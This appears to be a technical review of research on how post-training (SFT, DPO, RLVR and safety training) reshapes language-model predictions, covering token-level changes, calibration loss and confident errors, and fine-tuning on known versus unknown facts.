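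The training recipes for the two 32-billion-parameter models differ in more than one way, and DAPO raised accuracy much more. On AIME 2024, the base model solved about 8% of problems, the SimpleRL model 26% and the DAPO model 45%. To isolate one difference, Meng and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with two settings of the upper clipping limit. These algorithms update the model in rounds, and within each round they stop pushing a token's probability up once it has grown by a set fraction. A common limit is 20%, which DAPO raises to 28%. The difference matters most for unlikely tokens. If its probability grew by exactly the limit each round, a token at 1% would need 22 rounds to reach 50% under the lower limit and 16 under the higher one.

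With the 28% limit, training changed more positions, and the base model had been confident at a larger share of the strongly changed ones. With the 20% limit, strong changes were rarer and concentrated at uncertain positions, although the most extreme changes were larger. So how often training strongly changed confident predictions depended partly on a limit that developers choose.

### Swapping tokens and comparing with SFT

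A small share of tokens can determine whether an answer is right. Meng and colleagues had the base model write solutions but took the next token from a post-trained model wherever the two models' predictions diverged by more than a threshold. On AIME 2024, replacing 3.9% of tokens, about 38 per solution, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, matching the SimpleRL model. Matching the DAPO model's accuracy of over 44% required replacing 7.8% of tokens.

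They also ran the experiment in reverse, inserting the base model's token choices into the trained models' solutions. Replacing about 5% of the SimpleRL model's tokens, or 10% of the DAPO model's, brought accuracy back down to about 8%, even though many of the replacements looked harmless to a human reader.

Counting unchanged tokens is therefore a poor way to measure how much behavior has changed. A post-trained model that tells a user a week has eight days may differ from the base model only at the word "eight." The swaps do not test whether changes matter where the base model was confident, because the researchers chose positions by how much the two models' predictions differed. Swapping only at confident positions would test this.

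SFT changed predictions at many more positions than DAPO did, and it more often promoted tokens that had low probability under the base model. For SFT, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B for five passes on 42,000 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. In a separate comparison with the same amount of data and number of steps, SFT also changed the model's weights 2.4 times as much as reinforcement learning did, relative to the weights' size.

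Still, the positions that SFT changed strongly were more concentrated in regions of high base-model entropy than those that DAPO changed. This is compatible with the theory that SFT pushes hardest where the model confidently disagrees with an example, because those strong pushes can be rare. If a base model is well calibrated on the training examples, its 99% predictions are wrong only about one time in a hundred. Meng and colleagues suggest another possible cause, that the SFT model's text may look less predictable to the base model.

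### Different measures of change

The highest correlation between uncertainty and change comes from a small experiment in Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026). The base model, Qwen3-14B, wrote 64 tokens for each of 32 math problems, always choosing the most likely token. Verma then scored those 2,048 tokens with the base model and with a version trained with 200 steps of RLVR. Positions with higher entropy changed more in log-probability, with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly. The 5% of positions with the highest entropy accounted for half of the total change, and the half with the lowest entropy accounted for 0.2%. Verma concludes that reinforcement learning hardly changes tokens the model is confident about.

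By contrast, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Entropy* that the tokens they considered most important, which they called distinctive, were split almost evenly between high and low entropy. The ratio was 1.03 on one set of math problems and 0.99 on another. A token was distinctive if the model's prediction there differed sharply from its average prediction at the same position across several answers to the same question.

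These two results are compatible because they measure different things. The table sets out what each study compared.

| Study | Text scored | Predictions compared | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Post-trained model's | Base and post-trained | Base model's rank for the chosen token |
| Fei and colleagues | Post-trained model's | Base and post-trained | Agreement on the top token, and rank |
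| Wang and colleagues | RLVR model's | Base and RLVR | Which positions have the highest entropy |
| Meng and colleagues | RLVR model's | Base and RLVR | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
| Verma | Base model's | Base and RLVR | Change in one token's log-probability |
| Feng and colleagues | Several answers from one model | One answer and the average answer | Jensen–Shannon divergence |

Every row except the last measures a change from training. The fiftieth token may fall in the middle of a formula in one solution and in the middle of a sentence in another. The model can be nearly certain at both positions and still make very different predictions, so a token can be distinctive even when the model's prediction is not uncertain.

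Feng and colleagues have evidence that updates at confident positions can be useful. Updating only the 10% most distinctive tokens, about half of which had low entropy, gave better average results than updating the 20% with the highest entropy. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the averages were 50.7% and 45.4%. This result complicates the conclusion that only uncertain tokens matter, although Wang and colleagues found that their method mainly helped larger models.

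Meng et al. and Verma disagree about whether reinforcement learning overrides confident predictions. Differences in training probably explain much of the disagreement. Verma's run was mild and raised the single-attempt success rate by only 2.1 percentage points on 30 problems, whereas DAPO raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 37 points. Small training updates leave confident predictions nearly unchanged, whether or not the model's confidence makes the updates smaller.

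### What a comparison of log-odds would show

None of these measures can establish the strong reading, because the same shift in log-odds produces a smaller change in them when the model is confident. The table shows how much a uniform shift in log-odds against the model's most likely token would change two of the measures, assuming only one alternative token.

| Favorite's starting probability | Entropy (bits) | Fall in log-odds | Fall in log-probability | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
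|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 2 | 1.43 | 0.090 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.107 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.013 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 2 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

Training pushed equally hard in every row, yet entropy and the change in log-probability have a rank correlation of exactly 1. The correlation would weaken only slightly if the pushes varied in size. If they followed a bell curve centered on zero and were unrelated to the model's confidence, the rank correlation would still be about 0.95, as long as the total probability of all tokens except the most likely one typically varied by a factor of 30 from its midpoint. Real text seems to vary at least that much. In the sample from Wang and colleagues, entropy at the 80th percentile was nearly 70 times the median. Verma's correlation is therefore about what one would expect if training pushed just as hard where the model was confident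 as where it was uncertain.

The main divergence figures from Meng and colleagues also leave out some changes, because they kept only the most likely tokens that together reached 70% probability, as they did when generating text. Any token with more than 70% probability therefore counts as certain. If a token fell from 99.9% to 71%, a shift of 6 in log-odds, the divergence would still be zero. When they repeated the analysis without this cutoff, most positions still barely changed. The finding that changes are sparse therefore holds up, but it concerns probabilities rather than log-odds.

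To test the strong reading, researchers could take the base model's two most likely tokens at each position, compute the log-odds between them in both models, and plot the size of the shift against the base model's margin. A falling line would support the strong reading. A flat line would count against it, and a rising line would mean that training shifted confident predictions more. The researchers would need to choose both tokens from the base model's predictions alone. Using the trained model's new favorite would select for large shifts, since a token that overtakes a 99% favorite must have gained at least 4.6 in log-odds. Even a falling line would not be conclusive, because a comparison on existing text cannot ensure that the reward favored the second token equally at every level of confidence.

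The correlation between change and uncertainty also depends on which text researchers score. When they score text from the trained model, the base model has to predict sentences it might never have written. It may be uncertain throughout an unusual phrase the trained model has learned because the wording is unfamiliar, even if it would answer the user's question confidently in its own words. This makes change and uncertainty occur together more often.

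Scoring the base model's text, as Verma did, avoids that problem but creates another. Every scored token is the one the base model considered most likely. A token with a probability of 99% can rise by at most 0.01 in log-probability, while one at 50% can rise by up to 0.69. If post-training mostly makes these tokens more likely, those already near 100% can barely change. The comparison also leaves out contexts that only the post-trained model would reach.

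Results from RLVR also may not carry over to preference optimization. RLVR rewards correct answers, which usually favors the steps a capable model already takes confidently. People who compare responses may also reward warmth, caution or agreement, even where the model would confidently have said something else. Llama-2-Chat went through RLHF after SFT, so comparing it with the base model doesn't separate their effects. The other two chat models that Lin and colleagues studied had only SFT.

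### Refusals as a possible reversal

Safety training is meant to stop models from giving harmful answers, which base models often do. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to base models and their chat versions. The base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, and its chat version gave none. For Gemma-7B, the share fell from 85.4% to 2.1%.

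Gemma's overall rate fell by 5.6 in log-odds, and Llama's fell by at least 5.4 if the chat model's true rate is no more than 1%. Either shift would take an answer from 99% probability to below 50%. So when post-training directly opposes a behavior, it can shift the odds enough to overcome a large margin.

It is less clear whether the base models were confident in complying. An average of 68.6% could mean that Llama nearly always complied with two thirds of the instructions and almost never with the rest, or that it complied with most of them only some of the time. Training would have reversed confident behavior only in the first case. Uncertainty about the opening token does not distinguish the two cases either, since it may reflect only a choice of wording.

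Qi and colleagues also compared each chat model with its base model token by token, using harmful answers that another model had written. The KL divergence between the two models was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer. The chat models usually began refusals with stock phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a chat version of Gemma-7B opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

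Lin and colleagues found that the base model gave increasing probability to the chat model's tokens as an ordinary answer went on, which could suggest that training left the later tokens alone because the base model was more confident there. Qi and colleagues offer a different explanation for harmful answers. People who write SFT examples rarely begin with a harmful answer and then turn to a refusal. In RLHF, once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never reaches the later part of a harmful answer. The model's predictions for that later part can survive because training seldom covers it, regardless of how confident the model is.

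Two newer training methods support that explanation because the changes they produce extend further into the response. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety before it answers. It reports a high KL divergence from the base model throughout the reasoning and final answer on safety prompts, but a very low divergence on general prompts.

In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the aligned model assesses the user's intent before deciding whether to help. Its divergence from an unaligned counterpart was spread across this assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. Safety training can therefore change later tokens too, if that is where the model decides whether to help.

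## Calibration before and after post-training

Token-by-token comparisons show where a model's predictions changed, but not whether its confidence in the new predictions matches its accuracy. Suppose a base model answers 1,000 trivia questions with 40% confidence in each answer and gets 400 right. If post-training raises its confidence to 90%, the increase is justified if the model now gets 900 right, but the model is overconfident if it still gets only 400 right.

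Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. In the example, the error rises from 0 to 0.5 in the first case and stays at 0 in the second.

Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that calibration got worse after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that calibration gets worse even when accuracy improves.

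### Why pretraining calibrates a model and rewards may not

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) attribute the calibration of base models to the cross-entropy loss. If a model gives its top answers 70% probability but only 60% of them are right, it can reduce its loss by making those answers slightly less likely. Pretraining tends to find such easy improvements. To be calibrated on answers longer than one token, the model must also be able to predict, before it starts writing, which answer it is likely to give.

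The experiments covered models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets and grouped sampled answers by meaning. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated in any of these styles.

A reward for correct answers has a different optimum from cross-entropy. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 40%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model splits its probability 60–40, but sampling from that split gives the right answer only 52% of the time, while always choosing the first answer gives it 60% of the time. Training for accuracy alone therefore favors complete confidence even when the right answer is uncertain, although a KL penalty limits this effect.

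### Confident errors in five pairs of models

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared the base and post-trained versions of five models on 22,267 factual questions. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and the rest came from TriviaQA. The models always generated their most likely next token. The researchers measured confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its confidence was at least 95%.

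| Model | Confident errors, before → after | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

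Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. Two annotators checked 500 of them and confirmed that 98.6% were real factual errors. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the increase was 16-fold because the post-trained model gave about four times as many confident answers, and each was about four times as likely to be wrong.

LLaMA-3.1-8B gave 1,444 answers with at least 95% confidence before post-training and 5,592 after it, so at least 4,148 of the later ones were on questions where the base model had been less confident than that. Confident errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month.

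When the researchers drew ten more answers to each of these questions, the model also kept giving the same false answer for 68.4% of the confident errors. In base models, semantic entropy had a 78% chance of ranking a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one. After post-training, that fell to 51%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who measured uncertainty only after post-training would therefore wrongly conclude that the model had always been confident in many of these answers.

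*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by having base models score answers written by their post-trained versions. On TriviaQA, the calibration error for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.173 using the post-trained model's probabilities and 0.031 using the base model's. The base model was less confident in the same answers, and its confidence roughly matched their accuracy. On Natural Questions, the error fell only from 0.453 to 0.246, so the base model was also poorly calibrated on that dataset.

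These results fit the weak reading, since much of the change happened where the base model was unsure. But they also show that post-training produces false confidence in those same cases. For example, a base model might give several possible birthplaces for an obscure writer, none with much confidence, while its post-trained version might give one of them with near certainty and be wrong.

### How much comes from the chat template

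Post-trained models normally receive questions in a chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, while base models receive plain text. Huang and colleagues also gave three post-trained models questions as plain text, to separate the effect of the template from the effect of training.

| Model | Base model | Post-trained, plain question | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
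| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Without the template, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the increase. The counts only partly support this, because about half of Mistral's additional errors remained without the template, but only a third of Qwen's and a seventh of LLaMA's did. The plain prompt also left out two worked examples that the base models had seen, so the template was not the only thing that changed.

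*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports a cleaner test on six pairs of pretrained and post-trained models. Both models in each pair received the same plain prompt for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Post-training raised the calibration error by an average of 0.131, and adding the template raised it by another 0.027, so most of the increase on this test came from the change in weights. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when the user supplied it, by 16 to 27 percentage points depending on the measure of confidence.

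### Confidence at each stage of training

Huang and colleagues also followed Tülu 3, an open series of models built on Llama 3.1 8B, through its training stages. The last column gives the average log-odds between the two most likely first tokens of an answer.

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | First-token entropy (bits) | Lead of the top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
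| Base | 63 | 4% | 5.2 | 1.26 |
| SFT | 258 | 8% | 4.1 | 1.47 |
| DPO | 621 | 12% | 3.1 | 1.78 |
| RLVR | 852 | 13% | 2.8 | 2.02 |

Every stage made confident errors more common, including RLVR, which rewards only answers that pass a check. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in Olmo 2 7B, whose calibration error on TriviaQA rose from 0.163 after SFT to 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after RLVR.

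Confident errors became nearly 14 times as common, although the top token's average lead grew by less than 0.8. Counting answers above a fixed threshold can make a modest shift in log-odds look dramatic, because many answers may start just below the threshold.

The number of confident errors also depends on answer length. In Zephyr, a series built on Mistral-7B, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT and then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT model answered in full sentences, and ordinary variation in wording lowered its average token probability. With the threshold at 80%, the SFT model made more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 compared with 1,341.

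Length complicates comparisons of entropy too. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) measured uncertainty over whole responses, including when they end. Fine-tuning generally reduced entropy, though the amount varied widely between tasks. After controlling for length, they found that entropy per token was linked nearly three times as strongly to differences in meaning in fine-tuned models as in base models. This suggests that some of the lost entropy was uncertainty about wording, which would make base models look more uncertain about their answers than they are. This matters less for Tülu 3, whose answers averaged about three tokens at every stage.

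### Where in the network confidence appears

Huang and colleagues studied how a confident error forms by applying the model's output layer to its intermediate layers. This technique, called the logit lens, shows which token the model would rank highest if it stopped at that layer. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the top token's lead stayed below about 0.3 through layer 26, then rose above 4 within three layers.

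They conclude that overconfidence emerges only in the late layers. However, confident right answers showed the same late jump, and so did the base model's few confident errors. The researchers selected all of these answers for ending with at least 95% confidence, so the probe shows how confident answers form in general and provides little evidence about what post-training changed. Entropy at layer 16 was already much lower in the post-trained model, so the change may begin before the late layers.

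The probe is more informative about the correct answers that the models failed to give. When post-trained models made confident errors on TriviaQA, the first token of the correct answer typically ranked fifth or sixth. On PopQA, it typically ranked 42nd in Mistral-7B and 16th in Qwen3-8B. Some of these errors therefore concern facts the model has partly learned. Qwen3-8B placed the Battle of Waterloo in France with 98.9% confidence, although Belgium had ranked second at layer 16. On many obscure questions, there was little sign of the correct answer.

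### Did the models lose answers they knew?

In the main comparison by Huang and colleagues, accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points, including a drop from 55.3% to 45.6% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. It would count against the weak reading if the models stopped giving correct answers to which they had assigned high probability.

The paper's results are inconsistent on whether accuracy fell. A breakdown by dataset, whose error counts match those of the chat-template experiment, shows accuracy rising by 9 to 15 points in every pair it lists. Base Mistral-7B scores 52.3% in the main comparison but about 36% in the breakdown. Confident errors increased sharply in both sets of results, so that finding does not depend on which accuracy figures are right.

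Prompt format could explain at least part of the fall. The base models saw two examples of short answers, while the post-trained models got an instruction in a chat template, and the researchers scored answers by matching text. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the same prompt for both versions, accuracy rose in all six pairs. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) tested seven pairs on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy changed by −2.6 to +3.0 points, but calibration error rose from at most 0.07 to at least 0.33 in every pair.

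The totals in the main comparison also provide little information about which answers the models lost. LLaMA-3.1-8B gave 2,163 fewer right answers after post-training, but its base version had given only 1,406 right answers with at least 95% confidence. The base version must therefore have given at least 757 of the lost answers with less than 95% confidence. The post-trained model might have kept all 1,406 high-confidence answers, or it might have lost many of them while gaining other right answers. To find out, researchers would need to compare the two versions' answers to each question, using the same prompt for both.

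### What simple corrections imply about the strong reading

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Hu and colleagues found that average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% after post-training, with no comparable gain in accuracy. Post-training could still be shifting log-odds equally whatever the starting confidence, because the shift of 2.6 that takes 40% to 90% would take 95% only to 99.6%.

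Temperature scaling makes a model less confident without changing which answer it prefers, by dividing all of its log-odds by one number, the temperature. A method called DACA chooses the temperature that best matches a post-trained model's probabilities to its base model's on questions where both prefer the same option. In tests by Tan and colleagues, DACA reduced the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU from 0.107 to 0.047.

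If dividing the logits by a single temperature restores much of the lost calibration, post-training may have roughly multiplied all the log-odds by the same factor. With two options, doubling the log-odds would raise a 60% answer to 69%, an 80% answer to 94% and a 99% answer to 99.99%. The 99% answer would change least in probability but most in log-odds, the opposite of what the strong reading predicts. However, a temperature that works on average doesn't show that individual answers followed this pattern. The evidence also covers only training that strengthened the model's preferred answer, and training that rewards a different answer might have a different effect.

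Training a model on things it already knows can also make it overconfident on other questions. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B separately on science questions it could already answer and on ones it could not. With known material, accuracy on test questions leveled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, until it averaged above 85% on right and wrong answers alike. With unknown material, confidence and accuracy rose together.

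### Restoring calibration

Post-trained models seem to retain much of the base model's information about confidence. Tan and colleagues trained a linear map from the final internal state of the post-trained Olmo 2 7B to that of its base model. Confidence computed from the mapped state had a calibration error of 0.031 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.212 for the post-trained model's own probabilities. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a direction in base models' activations that tracks confidence. In all three model families tested, moving the post-trained models' activations along this direction changed the confidence they stated.

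Hu and colleagues averaged the weights of base and post-trained models. For Gemma-3 12B, an even mix scored 44.1% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 42.4% for the base model and 39.8% for the post-trained model. This suggests that post-training had made some knowledge harder to use without erasing it. The mix had about half the post-trained model's calibration error (0.27 versus 0.53), but it scored lower on following instructions (48% versus 77%) and on a test of avoiding toxic text (43 versus 86), where it did no better than the base model.

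More training can also improve calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that SFT restored calibration in Qwen3 models that had been through reinforcement learning, with an average calibration error of 0.034. The choice of examples affected accuracy, which fell from 92.5% to 83.1% when Qwen3-4B was trained on the original solutions to a set of math problems, but rose to 94.6% when it was trained on its own correct solutions. Wang, Shi and colleagues penalize overconfidence only on examples the model already knows, which cut Llama3-8B's calibration error by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

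*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) finds that fine-tuning can restore calibration without hurting performance, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, pushing performance further makes good calibration no longer fully attainable.

Huang and colleagues tried to prevent the damage during DPO. If each pair of responses appears in the data once, with one verdict, the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the two move apart, and no finite gap is enough. The researchers therefore capped the gap. Let G be the increase since the start of training in the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. Once β × G reaches

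3.8 × exp(−entropy / maximum possible entropy)

the pair no longer affects training. The entropy is the reference model's uncertainty about the first token, so the cap is tighter where that model is less sure. The difference is small: in Mistral-7B, the cap falls from 3.8 at zero entropy to 3.1 at 3 bits.

The post-trained Mistral-7B was trained further on 3,000 preference pairs, using either ordinary DPO or the capped version. After one pass through the data, the model made 1,591 confident errors with the cap and 1,630 without it. After eight passes, it made 1,559 with the cap, 35.3% fewer than the 2,409 without it, and accuracy was 47.6% with the cap and 43.8% without it. The model had made 1,615 confident errors before this training began, so the cap mostly prevented an increase and did little to reduce the original number.

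Adapting the cap to uncertainty seems to have made little difference. In a pilot on 2,000 questions, ordinary DPO produced 153 confident errors, compared with 142 with a fixed cap and 138 with an adaptive one. With Qwen3-8B, ordinary DPO did not cause runaway growth in the top token's lead, and the cap had almost no effect.

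## Fine-tuning on facts the model knows and does not know

Fine-tuning experiments can show which training examples changed which answers, whereas calibration studies can't because they compare finished models. Researchers sort facts by how well a base model knows them, fine-tune the model on facts from a chosen group, and then test it on other questions.

### Estimating what a model knows

One way to measure a model's knowledge of a fact is to ask the same question many times and count the right answers. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this with PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples, because the choice of examples can change the answer. For each prompt they recorded 16 random samples and the top answer, found by always choosing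 the most likely next token. This gave 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in total. They used the counts to sort the facts into four groups.

| Group | Ten top answers | 160 sampled answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All right | Not needed | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Some right | Not needed | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
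| Weakly known | None right | Some right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | None right | None right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The "highly known" and "unknown" groups are less extreme than their names suggest. An answer that leads its only rival by 60% to 40% under every prompt, a log-odds margin of just 0.4, counts as highly known. For the unknown group, the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which doubles the log-odds between tokens and makes unlikely answers rarer. A one-token answer with a 5% probability and a single rival would appear in about 0.3% of those samples, so 160 samples would miss it about 64% of the time. The unknown group therefore includes some facts where the right answer has a modest probability, as well as questions on which the model is confidently wrong. The scoring also adds a little noise, since 10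 of 100 answers that didn't match the answer key were paraphrases or differed from it only in how specific they were.

Reading the probability of the right answer directly takes much less compute, although variation in wording can again make a model look less sure than it is. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, but they show the model the right answer, which may be easier to recognize than to recall. Another version proposes an answer and measures the probability that the model calls it true. Gekhman and colleagues compared this version with repeated sampling when each labeled a similar share of facts as unknown. After fine-tuning, the model correctly answered far more of the facts this version had labeled unknown than of those sampling had, so sampling was better at finding facts the model lacked.

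A third method uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers record the activations for true and false statements, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate the two groups. Probes can detect knowledge that doesn't appear in a model's answers, but their accuracy varies. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), probes tested on Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified 97% of statements about Spanish translations but only 77% of a set of general facts. A probe may also respond to something that merely tends to accompany truth. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that one of its probes responded partly to how normal a statement seemed.

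None of these methods measures a margin exactly, though sampling comes closest to measuring how a model will behave.

### Learning new facts and losing old ones

Gekhman and colleagues drew their questions from EntityQuestions, a collection of simple questions about people, places and works. About a third of the facts were unknown to the model and about a quarter were highly known. They built training sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of unknown facts and trained the model for 50 passes, by which point it had memorized every answer. No subject or answer appeared in both the training and test sets.

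The model learned known facts much faster than unknown ones. Its accuracy on separate questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the training data, when it could reproduce most of the known facts but only a small share of the unknown ones.

The model learned unknown facts more slowly, which is consistent with the finding that SFT pushes hardest where the model disagrees with an example. Known facts needed little change, because the right answer was often already the model's first choice. An unknown answer has to rise much further in probability, and learning one obscure birthplace is unlikely to help with the next.

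The effect on other questions is more informative. The researchers trained separate models on each group of facts, and another on the natural mixture. The table gives each model's accuracy on the test questions at its best stage of training and after all 50 passes.

| Training facts | Highly known questions | Maybe known questions | Weakly known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7% → 98.4% | 60.1% → 58.8% | 9.0% → 8.5% |
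| Maybe known | 98.4% → 97.5% | 69.9% → 68.2% | 12.1% → 12.9% |
| Weakly known | 95.0% → 73.5% | 59.2% → 55.8% | 8.6% → 17.2% |
| Unknown | 95.6% → 55.8% | 52.9% → 36.6% | 6.5% → 12.2% |
| Natural mixture | 98.0% → 95.5% | 67.6% → 61.7% | 14.1% → 14.8% |

At the best stage of fine-tuning, the choice of training facts made a difference of 17 percentage points on maybe known questions but less than 4 points on highly known ones, as the weak reading predicts. This result also complicates the superficial alignment hypothesis, as Gekhman and colleagues point out, because the choice of facts should hardly matter if fine-tuning taught only style and format.

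After 50 passes on unknown facts, the pattern reversed. Accuracy fell by 40 points on highly known questions and by 16 points on maybe known ones. Highly known questions had more correct answers to lose, but they also lost a larger share of them, 42% compared with 31%. None of the training examples contradicted those answers. The damage came from training on other facts, which changed weights that all questions share. With the natural mixture, accuracy fell by only 2.5 points on highly known questions and 5.9 on maybe known ones, so the weak reading fits again when the disruption is mild.

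We can't convert these losses into shifts in log-odds, because the highly known group may include answers with small margins. A model that answers wrongly after training may have forgotten the fact, or may still encode it but produce something else, and the researchers didn't try to separate the two.

They did find a simple relationship between what the model had learned and how well it did on the test:

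accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Here accuracy is in percent, and K and U are the known and unknown facts the model has learned so far, each as a share of the training set. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. If half the training set is unknown facts, the equation predicts that learning them will lower accuracy by about 4 points. With such a training set, accuracy actually fell from 43.0% at its best stage to 38.8% at the end. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on seven kinds of question that were absent from training, though by less. For example, training on unknown answers to "Where is this place?" could make the model worse at "Who founded this company?"

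Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, as did removing the unknown facts. The researchers also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then got 61.8% of the questions it answered right, and this accuracy held through all 50 training passes. But the replacement also suppressed some right answers. At the best stage, the model answered only 58.7% of questions, so it got about 36 out of every 100 right, compared with 43 without the replacement.

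The experiments used one model, short factual answers and SFT. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that their findings may also apply to DPO but didn't test this. Their results show that training on new facts harms existing knowledge, but they don't show what the model learns from an answer it can't connect to anything it knows. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) later described a possible mechanism, in which the names a model learned as answers became more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

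### What a model learns from questions it can't answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that a model fine-tuned on questions it can't answer learns a "blind guess". Suppose the questions are multiple choice with four options, and the answer is B for half of them and C for the other half. If the model assigns equal probability to all four options, its average loss is 1.39. If it splits its probability evenly between B and C, the loss falls to 0.69, even though it has learned nothing about the subject. The researchers predicted that a model would give the same blind guess to new questions it couldn't answer.

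To test this, they changed only the training answers for unfamiliar questions. They started with Llama 2 7B. For MMLU, they measured a question's familiarity by the probability the model gave the right answer before fine-tuning. For TriviaQA, they measured it by counting how many of 12 sampled answers to the question were wrong.

Two models were trained with SFT on MMLU. For unfamiliar training questions, the first model's target answers were split evenly among the four letters, and the second's were only B or C. Both models usually chose the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even split among all four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

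The same thing happened on TriviaQA. As test questions became less familiar, a model trained to answer "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question gave that reply more often, while a model trained on the true answers to those questions gave more wrong answers.

Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. The researchers used PPO with a reward of 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among MMLU's four choices averages −1.75. When declining to answer also earned −3, the model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions. When declining earned 0, it learned to decline them. Under the second reward, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model has more than a 60% chance of being right, so the reward favors answering familiar questions and declining unfamiliar ones.

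This evidence supports the claim almost directly. When the researchers changed what training rewarded or demonstrated, behavior changed mostly on questions beyond the model's knowledge. Because they controlled the training data, we can rule out the explanation that the unfamiliar questions happened to have different answers.

But in the experiments above, training always favored the right answer on familiar questions, so it never conflicted with what the model knew. One further TriviaQA model comes closer to testing such a conflict. It was trained on "I don't know" replies just as often, but they were no longer tied to unfamiliar questions. Its behavior then did not depend on how familiar a test question was. So the model learned to withhold even answers it knew when the training examples didn't distinguish known from unknown questions.

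Kang and colleagues also measured whether the model had the right answer, which isn't quite the same as how sure it was. A question would count as very unfamiliar even if the model gave 99% probability to a wrong letter. Such questions were probably rare, since base models are usually well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the experiment doesn't show what happens to them.

Reward models also made blind guesses. The researchers trained them to give 1 to a correct answer and 0 to an incorrect one. When all the unfamiliar answers in the training data were correct, the models' scores for unfamiliar answers drifted toward 1, whether or not the answers were right. When all the unfamiliar training answers were incorrect, the scores drifted toward 0.

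In reinforcement learning for longer texts, reward models did more harm by overrating responses than by underrating them. Kang and colleagues therefore trained conservative reward models, which avoid giving high scores to unfamiliar material. Language models trained with these wrote biographies and plot summaries that were more factual than those from models trained with ordinary reward models.

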